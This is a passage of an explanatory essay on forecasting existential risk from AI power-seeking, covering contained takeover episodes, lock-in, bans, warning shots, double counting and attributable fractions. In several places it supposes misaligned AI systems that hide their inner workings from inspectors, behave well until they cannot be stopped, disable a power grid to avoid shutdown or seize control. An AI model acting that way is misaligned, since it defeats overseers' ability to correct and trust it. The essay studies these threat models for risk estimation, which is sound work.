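| AI systems prevent humans from leaving Earth but can't control what happens there. | Real but limited | Contained branch, possibly an existential catastrophe |
| AI systems run the economy and the armed forces, and ignore human laws when they like. | Nominal | Direct pathway |
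| Humans hold a real share of power for 30 years, then the AI systems take the rest. | Temporary | Direct pathway |

The case in the last row may be the most common. Carlsmith doubts that shared power would be stable, because systems with long-term goals would still seek more power and their continued presence would give them opportunities to gain it. If he is right, most of these arrangements end either in disempowerment or in humans regaining control, and only a few last long enough to count as lock-in.

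A division would last only if something stopped each side from defeating the other. Extreme defence-dominance, a case MacAskill describes, could do this, particularly in space, where whoever first settled a star system might be able to hold it indefinitely. An enforceable treaty is harder to imagine. MacAskill's proposal for treaties between states requires each side to verify that the other's military AI will obey the agreement, and a misaligned system has good reason to hide its inner workings from inspectors. Renegotiation or a new weapon that favours attack could end the division.

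A lasting division also isn't always bad. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems may be the right path for humanity, provided people choose it knowingly and freely.

### A ban that nobody can lift

Carlsmith expects that a frightening enough failure could lead to large-scale bans on some automated systems. He points out that nuclear accidents contributed to deep cuts in nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that these cuts may have done more harm than good. A later government can reverse such a policy, so a ban counts as lock-in only if it stays in place after people have good reason to lift it.

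A ban on advanced AI has the same weakness as a government that shuts AI down, because it forbids the technology that could make it permanent. The enforcers might exempt themselves, which would bring the ban close to emergency rule. Or they might make the ban last using weaker tools. Finnveden and colleagues think that AI well below human level in some areas, or even the right mix of other technologies, could make a civilization extremely stable. They are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since that is compatible with complete stagnation.

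Under ordinary politics, a ban has many chances to fail. One state might defect, a secret project might succeed, or computing might become so cheap that nobody can police it. If the ban has a 5 percent chance of ending each century, it will probably be gone within 1,400 years. Even a delay that long is tiny compared with a future of millions of years.

### How bad the order has to be

Greaves suggests that an existential catastrophe might have to destroy 90 percent of the expected value of humanity's future, but says that 50 percent would also be a reasonable threshold. Suppose AI systems permanently keep 60 percent of the resources that humanity could have used, and create nothing of value with them. If value is proportional to resources, this loss is an existential catastrophe at the 50 percent threshold but not at the 90 percent threshold.

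People disagree even more about a permanent ban that keeps humanity on Earth. Finnveden and colleagues say that complex life on Earth will probably end in one to two billion years, while life in space might survive for trillions. Someone who values the future by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives would think the ban destroys far more than 90 percent of that value. Even if humanity had only a 1 in 10 chance of a trillion-year future in space, and would otherwise last a billion years on Earth, the ban would remove 99 percent of its expected lifespan. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live, rather than how many there are, might see no catastrophe at all.

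A lasting order might be good if it protects basic rights and changes only through voting or moral reflection. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some stability may be necessary to stop a worse order from taking hold. MacAskill is more worried about a dictatorship, partly because he thinks traits such as sadism and psychopathy are unusually common among the people most likely to become global dictators.

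The definition of existential catastrophe also affects how a forecaster should use the chance that an order lasts. Suppose a regime has a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent, and would destroy all future value if it did and very little if it didn't. If only *actual* losses count, 1 in 10 such takeovers is an existential catastrophe. If *expected* losses count, each takeover has an expected loss of about 10 percent of the future's value, so none of them reaches either threshold. With a 60 percent chance of permanence, every such takeover would pass the 50 percent threshold for expected losses, including those whose regimes collapse within a decade. The three-step chain is based on actual losses. A forecaster who counts expected losses has already included the chance of permanence and shouldn't multiply by it again.

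### The chain with illustrative numbers

Published figures don't supply any of the three inputs. Finnveden and colleagues estimate at least a 20 percent chance that a trillion-year society is possible, and think this is more likely than not if humanity meets no aliens. Both estimates are about what a determined institution could achieve with AGI, so neither gives the chance that a particular emergency government would last.

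MacAskill estimates that about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be, measured as variance, will be settled this century, mostly by events other than extinction or AI takeover. This doesn't give a probability of bad lock-in, because very different probabilities are consistent with it. In a simple model, the future is worth either everything or nothing, with even odds unless this century settles the matter. Variance then falls by a third if there is a 50 percent chance of a permanent bad order and no chance of a good one, if those chances are reversed, or if each is about 17 percent.

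The inputs below are therefore guesses, chosen to show how the chain works. Each possible world belongs in only one row, so a world in which a government enforces a permanent ban counts only once. The last three columns show each row's contribution to *r* under different judgements of value.

| Order | Added chance | Chance it lasts | Lasting order | Strict view | Middle view | Broad view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
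| Emergency control of AI | 5 points | 10% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.45% |
| Power divided with AI systems | 2 points | 10% | 0.20% | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.18% |
| Ban | 20 points | 1% | 0.20% | 0% | 0.06% | 0.20% |
| Total | | | 0.90% | 0.11% | 0.46% | 0.83% |

Under the strict view, 20 percent of lasting emergency governments, 5 percent of lasting divisions of power and no bans count as existential catastrophes. The shares are 60, 50 and 30 percent under the middle view, and 90, 90 and 100 percent under the broad view. Two forecasters who agree completely about politics and technology could therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of more than seven.

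The total depends about as much on the chance that emergency control becomes permanent as on the added chance of emergency control. On the middle view, raising the chance of permanence from 1 to 50 percent raises the total from 0.19 to 1.66 percent. Raising the added chance of emergency control from 1 to 15 percentage points raises the total from 0.22 to 1.06 percent.

The judgement of value should describe the orders that last, which may be worse than typical ones. Suppose half of emergency governments tolerate opposition and half are ruthless. A tolerant government has a 1 percent chance of lasting and, if it lasts, a 20 percent chance of being bad enough to count. For a ruthless one, the chances are 19 and 90 percent. The average chance of lasting is 10 percent. A forecaster who also averages the two judgements of value gets 55 percent, but the correct figure is about 87 percent because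 nearly all the governments that last are ruthless. Using the correct figure raises the contribution from emergency control from 0.28 to 0.43 percent.

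## Subtracting the baseline and crediting the lessons learned

The chains for war and lock-in both begin with an *added* chance, such as a contained episode raising the chance of great-power war by 5 percentage points. To estimate an added chance, a forecaster has to compare the world after the episode with a world where it never happened, which nobody will ever observe. The episode could also reduce risk, because governments and AI developers who have just lived through a trillion-dollar disaster may take precautions that stop a later AI system from taking over.

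### Total risk and added risk

Estimating the total probability of catastrophe doesn't require a baseline. If 11 of every 100 worlds that have a contained episode later suffer an existential catastrophe, the risk in such worlds is 11 percent, whatever the causes. The totals in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* are of this kind. Estimating the risk from AI power-seeking does require a baseline, because some of those 11 worlds would have suffered a catastrophe anyway.

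Imagine running each of the 100 worlds twice, once with the episode and once without it. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| With the episode | Without the episode | Worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 8 |
| Catastrophe | No catastrophe | 3 |
| No catastrophe | Catastrophe | 2 |
| No catastrophe | No catastrophe | 87 |

The total is 11 percent with the episode and 10 percent without it, a difference of 1 point. But *r* is 3 percent, because it does not count the 2 worlds that the episode saved. So *r* can never be negative, even when the net effect (here 3 − 2) is.

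A fair estimate of how an episode changes later risk compares worlds that are the same up to the moment of the episode, including their governments, the rivalries between them and the AI systems already in use. Without that control, worlds with an episode can look riskier even if the episode has no effect. Suppose a fifth of possible worlds are careless with technology and the rest are careful. Contained episodes occur in 30 percent of the careless worlds and 5 percent of the careful ones. The later risk of catastrophe is 20 percent in careless worlds and 2 percent in careful ones, whether or not an episode occurs. Worlds with an episode then have a 12.8 percent risk on average, and worlds without one have 4.8 percent. The gap of 8 points exists only because contained episodes and later catastrophes are both more common in careless worlds.

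### Ord's risk factors

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives this comparison a standard form. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen took the term "risk factor" from it, and the definition they cite also covers anything that makes people less able to respond to an existential catastrophe. Ord measures the size of a factor by how much total risk would fall if the factor were as small as anyone could make it:

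contribution of F = P(X | *f* = *f*sq) − P(X | *f* = *f*min)

X is an existential catastrophe, *f*sq is the current (status quo) level of the factor F, and *f*min is its lowest achievable level. The vertical bar here means "if someone set the factor to this level" rather than "in worlds where the factor happens to have this level".

In *#72*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord imagines pressing a button that rules out any war between great powers for the next century, and guesses that this would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. He puts the total at 1 in 6, so great-power war would contribute about 1 in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. That is far more than the risk from asteroids, although an asteroid could end humanity directly and most wars could not. For climate change, he guesses that the direct risk is about 1 in 1,000 over the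 century and that its contribution as a risk factor is between 0.1 and 1 percent. Such contributions overlap, so they don't have to add up to the total.

A contained episode fits the same formula. On Carlsmith's numbers, the status quo level is an 8.1 percent chance of a contained episode, and the lowest possible level is zero. If each episode raises the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point on balance, as in the table of 100 worlds, contained episodes add about 0.08 points to total risk. If episodes never prevented anything, each would raise the risk by *r*, or 3 points, and they would add about 0.24 points. If episodes lower the risk on balance, their contribution is negative, and they become what Ord calls a security factor, something that lowers existential risk, as he suggests better education might.

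Ord also warns that the concept is easy to abuse. Almost anything people care about could plausibly raise or lower existential risk a little, so they may persuade themselves that whatever they already wanted to work on reduces it. Forecasters face a similar temptation with contained episodes, since someone who thinks indirect pathways are a distraction can credit an episode with enough useful lessons to cancel out the risk it adds.

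*A critique of The Precipice*, written as an exercise in finding weaknesses in the book, praises Ord's treatment of risk and security factors but doubts his probabilities. It argues that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and that forecasters of unprecedented events get almost no feedback on their errors. Subtraction makes this problem worse. If the totals of 11 and 10 percent could each be wrong by 3 points in either direction, their difference could be anything from −5 to +7 points. It is safer to estimate the two middle rows of the table directly, by asking which catastrophes an episode could cause and which it could prevent. The result then doesn't depend on an estimate of the 8 worlds that end badly either way.

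### What people might learn from a failed takeover

A warning shot is an AI failure that alarms people but leaves them in control. Carlsmith thinks there is a good chance of some warning shots. If capabilities grow over years, weaker systems will probably misbehave first, while people can still switch them off. A jump from harmless to overwhelming in a few days would leave no time for a warning, but his argument doesn't depend on one. After a warning shot, researchers have a real failure to study, companies become more reluctant to deploy similar systems, and governments have a reason to regulate. He calls this a corrective feedback loop. People already correct many other technologies this way, and the more damage AI systems do, the harder people will try to stop them.

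He doubts that this will always be enough, partly because developers can notice a problem without solving it. They might train a system until the bad behaviour disappears from their tests without changing the objective that caused it. The fix would then seem to work until a more capable system faced a situation the tests didn't cover.

The systems may also work against the correction. Carlsmith compares a misaligned AI system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but "isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up". A system that understands why people shut down its predecessor has a reason to behave well until it can't be stopped. The failures people see would then come mostly from systems too weak or clumsy to hide their aims, and engineers who studied only those failures might learn the wrong lesson about systems that can hide them.

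Competition can also weaken the response. A warning has to change the behaviour of everyone who can build a dangerous system, and their number may grow as the technology spreads. If the most cautious company pauses for a year and its rivals don't, the main result may be that a less cautious one builds the next system.

The size of the damage is evidence about how well people learn. Before misaligned systems did a trillion dollars of damage, they would probably have done a million, and then a billion. A forecaster should therefore assume that a society on the contained branch has probably already received several smaller warnings and responded too weakly. The larger shock might still prompt a strong enough response, through the kind of extreme backlash that Carlsmith described to Soares.

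Past disasters and near-disasters suggest that how much people learn from them varies a great deal. Wiblin and colleagues give examples in their introduction to the Ord interview. Kennedy and Khrushchev found the delays in their communications during the Cuban Missile Crisis so dangerous that they set up a direct link between their governments, which is the kind of correction Carlsmith hopes for. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British research facility and caused an outbreak. Investigators traced the leak to a badly maintained pipe. The laboratory got its licence back after repairs, but two weeks later the virus leaked again.

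Their most worrying example is Japan's biological weapons programme in the Second World War. A treaty against biological weapons directly inspired its founders, who reasoned that any weapons Western powers wanted to outlaw must be especially good. An AI system that had nearly taken over a continent's infrastructure would be a striking demonstration of what such systems can do, and one government might respond with a ban while another started a secret project.

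These cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the interviewers chose them for being surprising. They do show that "people will learn from it" can mean a lasting repair, a repair that fixes the wrong thing, or a new interest in the dangerous technology.

A contained episode could also leave people with less capacity to act on what they had learned. Ord makes a similar point about climate change, which he describes as a stressor on national and international relations. Governments have limited money, attention and goodwill, and what they use on one emergency is not available for the next. After the blackouts in the opening case, the engineers who could redesign AI oversight might spend years restoring the grid instead.

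### Grading episodes by size

How much people learn from an episode probably depends on how bad it was. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research divide loss of control into three degrees, based on how many people an event harms, how badly, and how hard it is to stop the harm. The lowest is "deviation", which covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. The middle degree is "bounded" loss of control. The highest is "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and includes human extinction.

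Stix and colleagues take their economic boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies identify events serious enough to need national planning. In the public summary of the 2011 assessment, the threshold for a hurricane, flood or earthquake was 100 million dollars of direct losses. The threshold differed for some other hazards, and Stix and colleagues say that none of their own boundaries is exact. But if 100 million dollars is roughly right, Carlsmith's high-impact threshold is 10,000 times higher.

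The two thresholds also measure different things. The American one marks the point at which a single event becomes a national problem for one country. Carlsmith's covers the whole world and adds together the damage from all misaligned power-seeking, so 300 incidents costing 5 billion dollars each would pass it even though none comes close alone. His threshold also excludes failures without power-seeking, while Stix and colleagues include what they call pure malfunctions, which have nothing to do with misalignment. The same event can therefore rank high on one scale and not appear on the other:

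| Event | Apollo Research's degree | Place in Carlsmith's tree |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system diverts 2 million dollars from its owner before an auditor notices. | Deviation | Below the threshold for premise 4 |
| An AI system disables a regional power grid to avoid shutdown, at a cost of 5 billion dollars. | Bounded | Below the threshold, unless similar incidents bring the total above 1 trillion |
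| A software fault blacks out a continent and costs 2 trillion dollars. No system sought power. | Bounded | Doesn't count towards premise 4 |
| The opening case, if the authorities restore the grid and no war follows. | Bounded | Contained branch |
| AI systems permanently rule over living humans. | None | Direct pathway |
| AI systems kill everyone. | Strict | Direct pathway |

The row marked "none" is a serious gap for anyone estimating takeover risk. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because its nature is so uncertain, but it is the outcome Carlsmith's report is about. Their scale is more useful at the lower end, where it distinguishes failures that Carlsmith's single threshold groups together.

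Those smaller failures let people learn with the least harm. A deviation that leads developers to find and remove a dangerous flaw does very little damage and might prevent a trillion-dollar episode later. This benefit belongs in the earlier premises of the six-premise estimate, so a forecaster who expects people to learn well from small incidents should give premise 4 a lower credence, and perhaps premise 3 as well.

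People can learn from small incidents only if they report them and agree on what counts as one. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI must identify, respond to and report. But Stix and colleagues found that definitions of loss of control differ widely. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, both written by large groups of experts, use the term only when there is no clear path to regaining control. Under a reporting rule with that definition, a developer that had shut down a rogue system within a day might have nothing to report. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a much broader definition, which would include a system that merely departs from rules its operators set. That definition would catch more of the useful cases, but also many trivial ones.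 Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", where people apply the term to minor events until nobody takes it seriously.

They also think that corrections would have to last indefinitely. In their view, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They think it highly unlikely that society would then avoid the threat forever, because misalignment and malfunctions will never disappear completely. Preparedness would mean continually keeping the vulnerability from turning into a disaster.

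This limits how much credit a temporary response deserves. Suppose the risk of AI takeover is 1 percent a year, and a contained episode frightens governments into halving it for ten years, after which they relax. By the end of the decade, the response has lowered the cumulative risk from 9.6 to 4.9 percent, a reduction of 4.7 points. If the annual risk then stays at 1 percent, the reduction after 50 years is only 3.1 points (36.4 percent instead of 39.5), because some of the worlds that escaped a takeover in the first decade suffer one later. The response lowers the long-run risk much more if governments use the ten years to make AI systems permanently safer.

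### A signed example

To weigh the harm against the lessons in the opening case, suppose the authorities shut down the logistics system in 2045. Nobody would know then whether the world is on the contained branch, because a second system might still take over before 2070. The forecaster therefore has to consider every later outcome, including takeover.

Suppose the episode adds 1 percentage point of indirect risk through war and lock-in. Without it, the chance of a later takeover would have been 12 percent, but governments and developers respond well enough to lower that chance to 9 percent. The episode adds 1 point of risk and averts 3, so total risk falls from 12 to 10 percent. The episode would then be a security factor in Ord's sense, but it would still be a disaster, with several trillion dollars of damage and perhaps many deaths.

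The 12 percent depends on what "without the episode" means. In this case, the logistics system never got an opportunity to seize resources, so its developers never learned that its objective was wrong and went on building more capable systems in the same way. But the episode could also have been absent because monitoring software stopped the attempt within an hour, or because the developers had found a way to give the system the right objective in the first place. Each of these worlds gives a different answer:

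| Why there was no episode | Later takeover risk without it | Total risk with the episode | Net effect of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw stayed hidden by luck | 12% | 10% | −2 points |
| Monitors stopped the attempt early | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Developers had solved the underlying problem | 4% | 10% | +6 points |

The monitored world has a slightly higher takeover risk than the 9 percent after a full episode, because a failure that hurts nobody causes less alarm. But it has no added risk of war or lock-in, so the totals are equal, and it also avoids trillions of dollars of damage. A decision about funding alignment research should use the last row, since success would remove both the episode and the flaw behind it, while a decision about funding monitoring should use the middle one. The episode lowers the risk only in the top row, which describes good luck rather than anything a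 funder could support.

Even in the top row, the sign of the net effect can easily change. A response that removes a quarter of the takeover risk averts 3 points when the baseline is 12 percent, but only half a point when the baseline is 2 percent. With 1 point of added indirect risk, the second case ends with a net increase of half a point. People who think takeover is unlikely, like most of the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises, therefore have less reason to expect the lessons to outweigh the harm. At a baseline of 12 percent, the response has to remove at least a twelfth of the takeover risk to offset the added point.

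The harm and the lessons may also come from the same policy. An international agency that controls all large data centres could prevent a second rogue system, but it could also become the permanent government described in the lock-in estimate. A forecaster who expects a very strong response to a contained episode should therefore raise their estimates of both the takeover risk averted and the lock-in risk added. Raising only one assumes that strict control will bring only benefits or only dangers.

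Forecasters should not deduct the 3 averted points separately from a six-premise estimate. Carlsmith treats warning shots and corrective feedback as reasons why premise 5 might be false, so his 40 percent credence already allows for them. Suppose he would have said 70 percent if he had expected people to learn nothing. The product of the six premises would then have been 9.0 percent instead of 5.1, so the expected corrections have already lowered the estimate by 3.9 points. Subtracting them again would give 1.2 percent. The premises do not cover the added indirect risk, at least on the narrow reading of premise 5, so the forecaster still has to add it.

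## Adding the pathways up without double counting

A forecaster can add indirect risk to a six-premise estimate only if no catastrophe appears in two of the terms. For any two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Adding the probabilities of two events double counts the worlds in which both happen, unless the probability of both happening is subtracted. The direct pathway and the contained branch are separate branches of Carlsmith's tree, so they can't overlap and their probabilities can be added without any subtraction. Overlaps appear when a forecaster changes what a premise means, borrows a figure from another estimate, or lists several routes on the same branch.

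### Five ways to count a catastrophe twice

**Widening premise 5 and adding a branch.** A forecaster who has widened premise 5 to cover any existential catastrophe that power-seeking leads to has already counted the wars and permanent dictatorships. With *r* at 10 percent, the widened premise gives a total of 5.9 percent. Adding 0.0811 × 0.10 for the contained branch counts the same 0.8 points twice and gives 6.8 percent. The forecaster is then using credences that sum to 104 percent, with 44 percent for premise 5 being true and 60 percent for it being false. Changing the 60 to 56 doesn't fix the error, because power-seeking by definition led to no existential catastrophe in those 56 percent of worlds, so *r* is zero there.

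Adding a separate branch for indirect catastrophes to Carlsmith's estimate could count some of them twice, because the extra percentage point or two he adds as a lump sum may already include them. If we take the lump sum as 1.5 points and *r* as 10 percent, adding everything gives 7.4 percent. If the 1.5 points already contained all the indirect risk, the total would be only 6.6 percent. Judging by his examples, the overlap is probably small, but a reader can't be sure. The same problem can arise whenever a lump sum comes without a list of the cases it covers. The forecaster can remove the overlap by stating that the lump sum covers only worlds where one of the first four premises is false.

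Counting a later AI takeover as an indirect pathway can lead to double counting. Suppose a forecaster sets *r* at 10 percent, with 1 point for war and lock-in and 9 points for a second AI system that takes over a few years after the first was shut down. Premise 5 already covers the second takeover, so the 5.1 percent already includes those worlds, and the branch should add about 0.08 points instead of 0.8. The forecaster can find the error by checking *r* for anything that ends with AI systems in control. A takeover in 2085 is outside premise 5, but it doesn't belong in *r* either, because the estimate stops at 2070.

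**Adding war, collapse and lock-in when one leads to another.** Imagine 1,000 contained episodes. War leads to an existential catastrophe in 5 of them, 4 end in unrecovered collapse, and 6 end in lock-in. Those figures add up to 15, but 3 of the collapses followed a war, and in 1 case the victor of a war set up the permanent regime. There are only 11 catastrophes:

5 + 4 + 6 − 3 − 1 = 11

If any catastrophe had involved all three, the formula would add it back once. The double counting happens because the list mixes causes with final states. War is a cause, while collapse and lock-in are final states. Sorting the episodes only by final state gives 1 extinction, 4 collapses and 6 lock-ins, which can't overlap. This count also includes the one collapse that no war caused, which may have happened because the authorities couldn't restart the power grid.

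**Counting the same war under AI and nuclear risk.** In *The Precipice*, Ord gives unaligned AI about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, and nuclear war about 1 in 1,000. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that he never says exactly what the AI estimate includes, and lists AI systems that destabilise nuclear strategies as one possibility. A war that begins with an AI intrusion could therefore be counted in the AI estimate, the nuclear estimate, or both. Double counting is most likely when someone estimates nuclear risk without asking what would start the war, because that estimate covers wars with any cause.

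The potential error can be tiny. In the illustrative chain for war, contained episodes add 0.0811 × 0.045 percent, or about 0.004 percentage points, which is 4 percent of Ord's nuclear figure. Under that chain's most pessimistic view of recovery, they add about 0.04 points, more than a third of Ord's figure. Even then, the error would distort a table of nuclear risk much more than it would distort a total that is mostly AI risk.

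### When simple addition is close enough

The size of an overlap depends on how the events are related. If one event has a 5 percent risk, another has a 3 percent risk, and they can't both happen, the chance that at least one happens is 8 percent. If they are independent, both happen in 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15 percent of cases, so the total is 7.85 percent. If the less likely event happens only when the other does, the total is 5 percent, and adding the two risks overstates it by 60 percent.

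Adding risks works well when they are independent and fairly small. Two independent risks of 10 percent add up to 20 percent, when the true combined risk is 19 percent. At 50 percent each, the sum is 100 percent and the true figure is 75. If two estimates are for the same event, adding them doubles the risk even when both are small, so two estimates of 0.1 percent for a single war add up to 0.2 percent. The overlap can never be larger than the smaller of the two risks, so if that risk is too small to affect a decision, there is no need to work out the overlap.

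Ord's table can serve as a test with more than two risks. Its main entries are AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made risks at about 1 in 30 each, other man-made risks at 1 in 50, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each. These add up to 19.0 percent. Treating them all as independent gives 17.8 percent, and Ord's own total is 1 in 6, or 16.7 percent. These differences hardly matter, because Ord says each entry could easily be three times too high or too low.

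An appendix to *The Precipice* discusses a strange effect of combining risks. Humanity has to survive all of them, so if the risks are independent, its chances of surviving each one multiply. The philosopher Adam Elga, who cites the appendix, gives an extreme example. If humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 percent chance of surviving another, its overall chance is 1.6 percent. Raising the 4 to 9 brings the overall chance to 3.6 percent, while raising the 40 to 80 brings it to only 3.2 percent, so five points of protection against the worse threat help more than forty against the other. Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked people to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks, and on average participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers suggest showing decision makers complete budgets instead, each labelled with its effect on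 total risk.

The effect is much weaker when every risk is small, and Elga says that Ord makes this point too. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90 and 99 percent, a small improvement against the larger risk is worth 10 percent more than the same improvement against the smaller one. If the first chance is 80 percent instead of 90, it is worth about 24 percent more. A forecaster with a total near 5 percent can ignore this, but it matters for someone like Soares, who puts the six-premise total at 69 percent. If the risk of an unrelated war falls by 1 percentage point, his estimate of the overall chance of survival rises by only about 0.3 points, because he expects AI systems to take over in most of the worlds that avoid the war.

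Adding probabilities also treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad. *Total existential risk*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two exceptions. A future full of suffering is worse than an empty one, so a percentage point of risk from a cruel permanent regime may deserve more weight than one of extinction risk. And some risks, as Ord notes, are more likely in worlds that had unusually good prospects, where a catastrophe would destroy more value. The article's example is AI, which could also help humanity achieve its potential.

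### Putting each case in the first category that fits

Another way to prevent overlaps is to put the categories in a fixed order and enter each catastrophe under the first one that fits. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) do this in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* for AI-related events that kill all or almost all humans. Their first category, unintentional events, covers cases with no intent to kill. In their example, robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels and other machine infrastructure replace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve.

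If there was an intent to kill, Critch and Tsimerman ask who had it, considering states, institutions such as companies, individuals and AI systems in that order. The killer doesn't have to want everyone dead. In their example for states, governments program fleets of drones to attack whenever a rival crosses a red line. Each counterattack crosses another line, and the fighting spreads until almost everyone has died. Critch and Tsimerman call this intentional because the attacks were meant to kill somebody. They compare it to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer is also guilty of murdering bystanders killed in the attack.

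Because AI systems come last, that category receives only the cases in which no state, institution or individual intended to kill. A nuclear war that an AI system deliberately provoked would go under states, since the governments that launched the missiles meant to kill people. A different order would give a different picture. Imagine 100 catastrophes of this kind:

- in 10, nobody intended to kill
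- in 20, only states did
- in 15, only companies or individuals did
- in 40, only AI systems did
- in 15, both a state and an AI system did.

| Category | States before AI systems | AI systems before states |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | 10 | 10 |
| States | 35 | 20 |
| Companies and individuals | 15 | 15 |
| AI systems | 40 | 55 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Both columns cover the same catastrophes, but states and AI systems look about equally dangerous in the left-hand column, while AI systems look almost three times as dangerous as states in the right-hand one.

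This taxonomy can't be used unchanged for indirect pathways. It covers only mass killing, so it has no place for a permanent dictatorship or for a collapse that leaves many survivors. It also sorts by intent to kill, which a system seeking money or computing power may not have. For an estimate like Carlsmith's, a better order for counting catastrophes is direct takeovers, then catastrophes that would not have happened without a contained episode, then misuse, nuclear war and everything else. In the pessimistic case above, the 0.04 percentage points of nuclear war risk would stay in the AI estimate, and Ord's nuclear figure would fall from 0.10 to 0.06 percent. Putting nuclear war first would remove those points from the AI estimate instead. The total is the same either way, but readers need to know which order the forecaster used.

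The rule has a drawback that health researchers know well. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much ill health different diseases cause around the world, also assigns each loss of health to a single cause. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* objects that this makes the causes look independent, as if removing one would prevent exactly the loss listed beside it. The table above can mislead in the same way. If each of the 15 shared catastrophes needed both a state and an AI system, removing the states' intent to kill would prevent 35 catastrophes, but the right-hand column lists only 20 for states.

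### Why shares of blame can exceed 100 percent

In epidemiology, a risk factor's "attributable fraction" is the share of cases that would not occur if people were not exposed to it. The 2017 Global Burden of Disease study attributed 39.1 percent of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8 percent to alcohol, 18.6 percent to high body mass index, 19.0 percent to a diet low in fruit and 7.3 percent to chewing tobacco. These fractions add up to 115.8 percent. The total can exceed 100 percent even if every figure is correct, because a man who would have avoided the cancer by giving up either cigarettes or alcohol is counted in both fractions.

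To find the share due to all five factors together, researchers often multiply the parts that each factor leaves unexplained, and subtract the result from 1. *Incident type 2 diabetes attributable to suboptimal diet in 184 countries* does this for several features of people's diets, and notes that the answer may be too high if the same people tend to have several of them. For the oesophageal cancers, the calculation is

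1 − (0.609 × 0.682 × 0.814 × 0.810 × 0.927) = 74.6 percent

This leaves 25.4 percent for other causes, which is also the figure in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*. That paper also divides up the 74.6 percent. The five factors acting separately account for 41.9 percent of all the deaths, and combinations of two or more account for the rest of the 74.6 percent.

A chain of causes can also push the sum above 100 percent. Smoking, inactivity and poor diet partly cause heart disease by raising blood pressure and cholesterol. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains that researchers may attribute the same case to all of these factors. The paper also describes this as an advantage, because people can prevent a case with several causes in several ways. A war that leads to a collapse is the same kind of chain.

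Sometimes the excess is only a mistake in the calculation. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, 20 percent of people have an exposure that doubles their risk of cancer, 30 percent have a different one that triples it, and nobody has both. The usual formula gives attributable fractions of 16.7 and 37.5 percent, which add up to 54.2, but the two exposures together account for only about 44.4 percent of cancers. The formula calculates each fraction as though everyone without that exposure had the ordinary risk. As shares of all the cancers that occur, the fractions are 11.1 and 33.3 percent, which add up to the correct 44.4. A forecaster would make the same mistake by calculating AI's share of a total that left out nuclear war, then nuclear war's share of a total that left out AI.

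Now suppose that a contained episode and a crisis between great powers affect the risk of existential catastrophe like this:

| | No great-power crisis | Great-power crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No AI episode | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| AI episode | 0.3% | 2% |

In a world with both the episode and the crisis, removing the episode would cut the risk from 2 to 0.5 percent, a reduction of 75 percent. Removing the crisis instead would cut it to 0.3 percent, a reduction of 85 percent. Of the 2 percentage points, 0.1 would exist anyway, the episode alone adds 0.2, the crisis alone adds 0.4, and the other 1.3 appear only when the two coincide. The reductions add up to 160 percent because removing either one eliminates those 1.3 points, so they are counted twice.

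One way to make the shares add up is to remove the causes in sequence. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* defines a sequential fraction as the extra reduction from removing one factor after others have been removed. If the episode is removed first, it gets 75 percent and the crisis gets 20. If the crisis is removed first, it gets 85 percent and the episode gets 10. Both orders total 95 percent, leaving 5 percent as background risk. The first-match rule produces the same kind of split when every catastrophe needs all of its listed causes. The top category then gets everything that its removal would prevent, which is a good reason to put the cause under study there. Each later category gets only what its removal would prevent after the earlier ones have been removed.

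Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, also divide a total according to a sequence. Their method suits causes that have a natural order, such as one that always comes before the other in time. If the order is arbitrary, a forecaster can calculate the split for every possible order and take the average. This is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Here there are only two orders:

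- AI episode: (1.5 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.85 points
- Great-power crisis: (0.4 + 1.7) ÷ 2 = 1.05 points

Adding the 0.1 points of background risk brings the total to 2 points. In effect, each cause's share is what it would add alone plus half of the 1.3 points that need both causes.

The Shapley split is useful when the shares have to add up to the total, as when someone tabulates risks by cause or a foundation divides a fixed budget. Ord proposes that if nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, the world should spend on each in proportion to its contribution to total risk. (*A critique of The Precipice* objects that neither Ord nor the article he credits for this principle proves it.) Anyone who follows this advice needs a rule for dividing shared risk, or the contributions will add up to more than the total.

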